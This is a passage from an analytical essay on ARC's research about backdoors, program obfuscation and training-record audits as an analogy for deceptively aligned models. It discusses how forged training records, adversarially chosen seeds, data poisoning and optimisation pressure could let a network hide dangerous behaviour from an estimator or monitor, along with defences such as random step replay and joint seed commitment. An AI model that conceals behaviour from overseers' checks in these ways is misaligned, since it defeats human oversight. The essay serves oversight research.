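The random trigger is the main weakness of the game as a model of AI. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that ARC studies backdoors because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training so that it can misbehave later. Such a model would decide when to misbehave through its own reasoning. Retraining works in the game because fresh examples rarely include a random trigger. It might fail against a deceptive model, because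 the same kind of training that produced the first could produce another.

### An obfuscated program also has a history

In the circuit result, the defender has only the finished function. Christiano and colleagues point out that a defender who had the secret key behind their construction could easily detect the trigger. ARC's post on the analogy suggests a variant of the game in which the defender sees the attacker's whole computation, much as an explainer would see a training run.

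Having a history doesn't set trained networks apart, because an obfuscated program also has one, consisting of the original program and the obfuscator's random bits. ARC doesn't make this comparison, but it follows from the definitions. A verifier can check a claimed history by running the obfuscator again with the same bits, just as it could rebuild a scrambled reversible circuit from the secret choices behind it. Because obfuscation doesn't change behavior, any explanation that predicts the original program's behavior also predicts the obfuscated program's.

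For the program about 3,127, the advice could be the version that divides by 53 and 59, together with the random bits used to obfuscate it. An estimator could then calculate the average output, $111/3{,}127$, from the primes. So obfuscated programs are not an exception to the claim that explanations exist. The matching sampling principle explicitly covers them, because ARC considers a special case in which the weights encode any program with a limit on its running time.

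An obfuscated program's history is in one way more useful than a trained network's. Replaying a training run only reproduces the weights, and no earlier stage of the run has to contain a version of the network that is easier to understand. An obfuscated program starts as an original program that somebody may have written by hand, and the definition of obfuscation guarantees that the two behave identically. If the original was itself a trained network, though, someone still has to explain that network.

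The difference that matters is whether the explainer had access to the process.

| Program | Explainer observed how it was made | Explainer has only the finished code |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated program | It can work from the original program | It can't efficiently recover facts that an equivalent program of the same size would hide |
| Trained network | ARC conjectures that an explanation can be found at about the cost of training | Possible for some small networks, unknown for large ones |

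A company that downloads a model without its training history is in the same position as someone who receives an obfuscated program without the original. The company may still be able to explain the model, but ARC's conjecture about training gives it no reason to expect that it can.

### Secrets in the training code

Access to the training process guarantees less than it seems to. In ARC's train-and-explain statement, the explainer may depend on the training algorithm, so it can have a secret built in, such as the factors of a number that the algorithm contains. If the algorithm always outputs the same obfuscated program, the secret can be the original program. But someone who has only the training code would have to undo the obfuscation to construct that explainer.

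A useful explainer would have to take training code as input and work without being designed for that particular code. If obfuscation is possible, it seems unlikely that a single explainer could do this for all training code, because the code could contain an obfuscated program that the explainer would have to explain from its finished form. This is an inference from the definitions, and proving it would first require defining "mechanistic". ARC could avoid the problem by restricting its claim, for example to gradient descent from random starting weights.

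That restriction would exclude the common practice of training an existing model further. Under ARC's statement, the existing weights would count as part of the training algorithm because they don't come from the seed. If the statement is true, an explainer exists for this case, but it might contain a complete explanation of those weights that nobody knows how to find. An explainer given only the history of the additional training could describe what changed, but it would have to explain the rest from finished weights.

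The same applies to a run that begins from random weights but imports something, such as a component that another company trained. A complete record has to include how each imported part came about.

### Records that mislead

So far this section has assumed that the training record is accurate. An outside auditor who receives a record from a developer can't assume this, and ARC lets its estimator rely on advice that it can't verify. ARC's statement doesn't cover dishonest records, so the following points are inferences from it.

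The simplest forgery is a training record that does not produce the weights supplied with it. Replaying the whole run would expose this, but that would take as much computation as the original training. If the record includes the weights before and after every step, an auditor could replay a random selection of steps instead. Suppose the auditor checks 1,000 steps of a 100,000-step run. The auditor would have a better than 99.99% chance of catching at least one false step if the forger falsified 1,000 of them, but only a 1% chance if the forger falsified one. A single false step that replaced the whole network would be easy to notice because the weights would jump, but a small change might not stand out.

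Replays of large runs may also fail to match the original exactly even when nobody has cheated. Training adds up numbers on many processors at once, and the order of the additions, which can vary between runs, affects how the results round. An auditor who allows for small differences gives a forger some room to hide changes.

A record can also be accurate in every step and still mislead, if the seed was not random. ARC's statement guarantees a small error on average over seeds, so an attacker can look for a seed on which the explainer does badly. Suppose the average squared error is $e$ and the attacker tries $k$ random seeds and keeps the worst. The largest of the $k$ errors can't exceed their sum, so the expected error satisfies

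$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(e_1,\ldots,e_k)\right]\le k\,e$$

Choosing among 1,000 seeds can therefore make the expected squared error up to 1,000 times as large. To restore the original bound, the estimator would need enough computation for about 1,000 times as many samples. Unless the attacker can predict which seeds are bad, this attack takes a lot of computation for a large model, because every seed requires a training run.

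The guarantee is useless if an attacker can choose every bit of the seed. The seed sets the starting weights, so the attacker could put a program of their choice into them and call them random. The explainer's replay of training would match perfectly, but the guarantee holds only on average over random seeds, so it doesn't cover a seed the attacker chose.

Developers and auditors could prevent this by choosing the seed together. The developer first fixes the training code and the data, and commits to a secret string of bits that can't be changed later. The auditor then publishes a random string, the developer reveals the secret one, and they combine the two by flipping the bits of one string wherever the other has a 1. The result is random as long as either party chose randomly. A standard generator can expand it into all the bits that training needs, so nobody can write the starting weights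 by hand.

Even with a random seed, an attacker who controls some of the training text can influence the network using only genuine training updates. ARC mentions such data poisoning as an exception to its argument for learning about the data from samples. The training record would contain the poisoned text and the weight changes it caused. An explainer could use both, but it would have to work out how those changes will affect the network's behavior on inputs that haven't occurred yet.

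### Could ordinary training obfuscate a network?

ARC considers it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as its cryptographic construction, and there are good reasons to agree. Gradient descent makes small changes that lower the loss. A cryptographic scheme usually works only when all of its parts are in place, so a partly built one would not lower the loss. Ordinary training also doesn't reward a network for being hard to analyze. Weight decay works against structure that makes the weights larger without making the network more accurate, as it did with the memorized answers in the modular addition experiment.

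Christiano and colleagues nevertheless think it is much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in an informal sense. Their evidence is that reverse engineering trained networks is still an open area of research, and the Alignment Research Center adds that most trained networks remain largely obfuscated to the people who study them. This is weak evidence for obfuscation in the sense that matters here, because a network that people can't read can still be easy for an algorithm to explain. The failure to explain AlgZoo's 432-weight network is also compatible with either view, since nobody has shown that the difficulty comes from anything like obfuscation.

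Read's formula is better evidence, because it shows that a program can defeat a particular detector without cryptography. Trained networks might contain similar arrangements by accident, with rare behavior spread over many parts that all look normal. Theorems about the worst case can't settle how often this happens, so it has to be studied empirically.

The danger is greater when training rewards a network for being hard to analyze. ARC's plan could do this, because it trains the model to lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe. If the estimator overlooks some kind of structure in the network, training can lower the estimate either by removing the dangerous behavior or by moving it into that structure. Training can produce the second result when researchers aim for it, as it did with the disguised activations in the tests of anomaly detectors. ARC wants an estimator that is robust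 to this pressure, which is part of why it thinks monitoring training is necessary.

Watching a training run might help less than watching someone deliberately obfuscate a program. Someone who obfuscates a program starts with the original, so a complete record contains a version that is easier to understand. If gradient descent moved a behavior into a form that the estimator fails to detect, the record would contain the updates that did so, but perhaps no simpler version of the result. The explainer would have to recognize the structure as it formed, using the same methods that had failed to detect it.

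Researchers could study this on small networks that they already understand, such as ones trained on modular addition. They could rewrite some of these networks without changing their behavior, as Read did with his formula, and give an explainer the weights of both versions. If the explainer predicted the originals well and failed only on the rewritten networks, ordinary training would not have obscured much, and the training history would be less necessary than ARC believes. If it failed on the originals too, but an explainer with the same computing budget and the training history succeeded, that would be evidence for using the training history.
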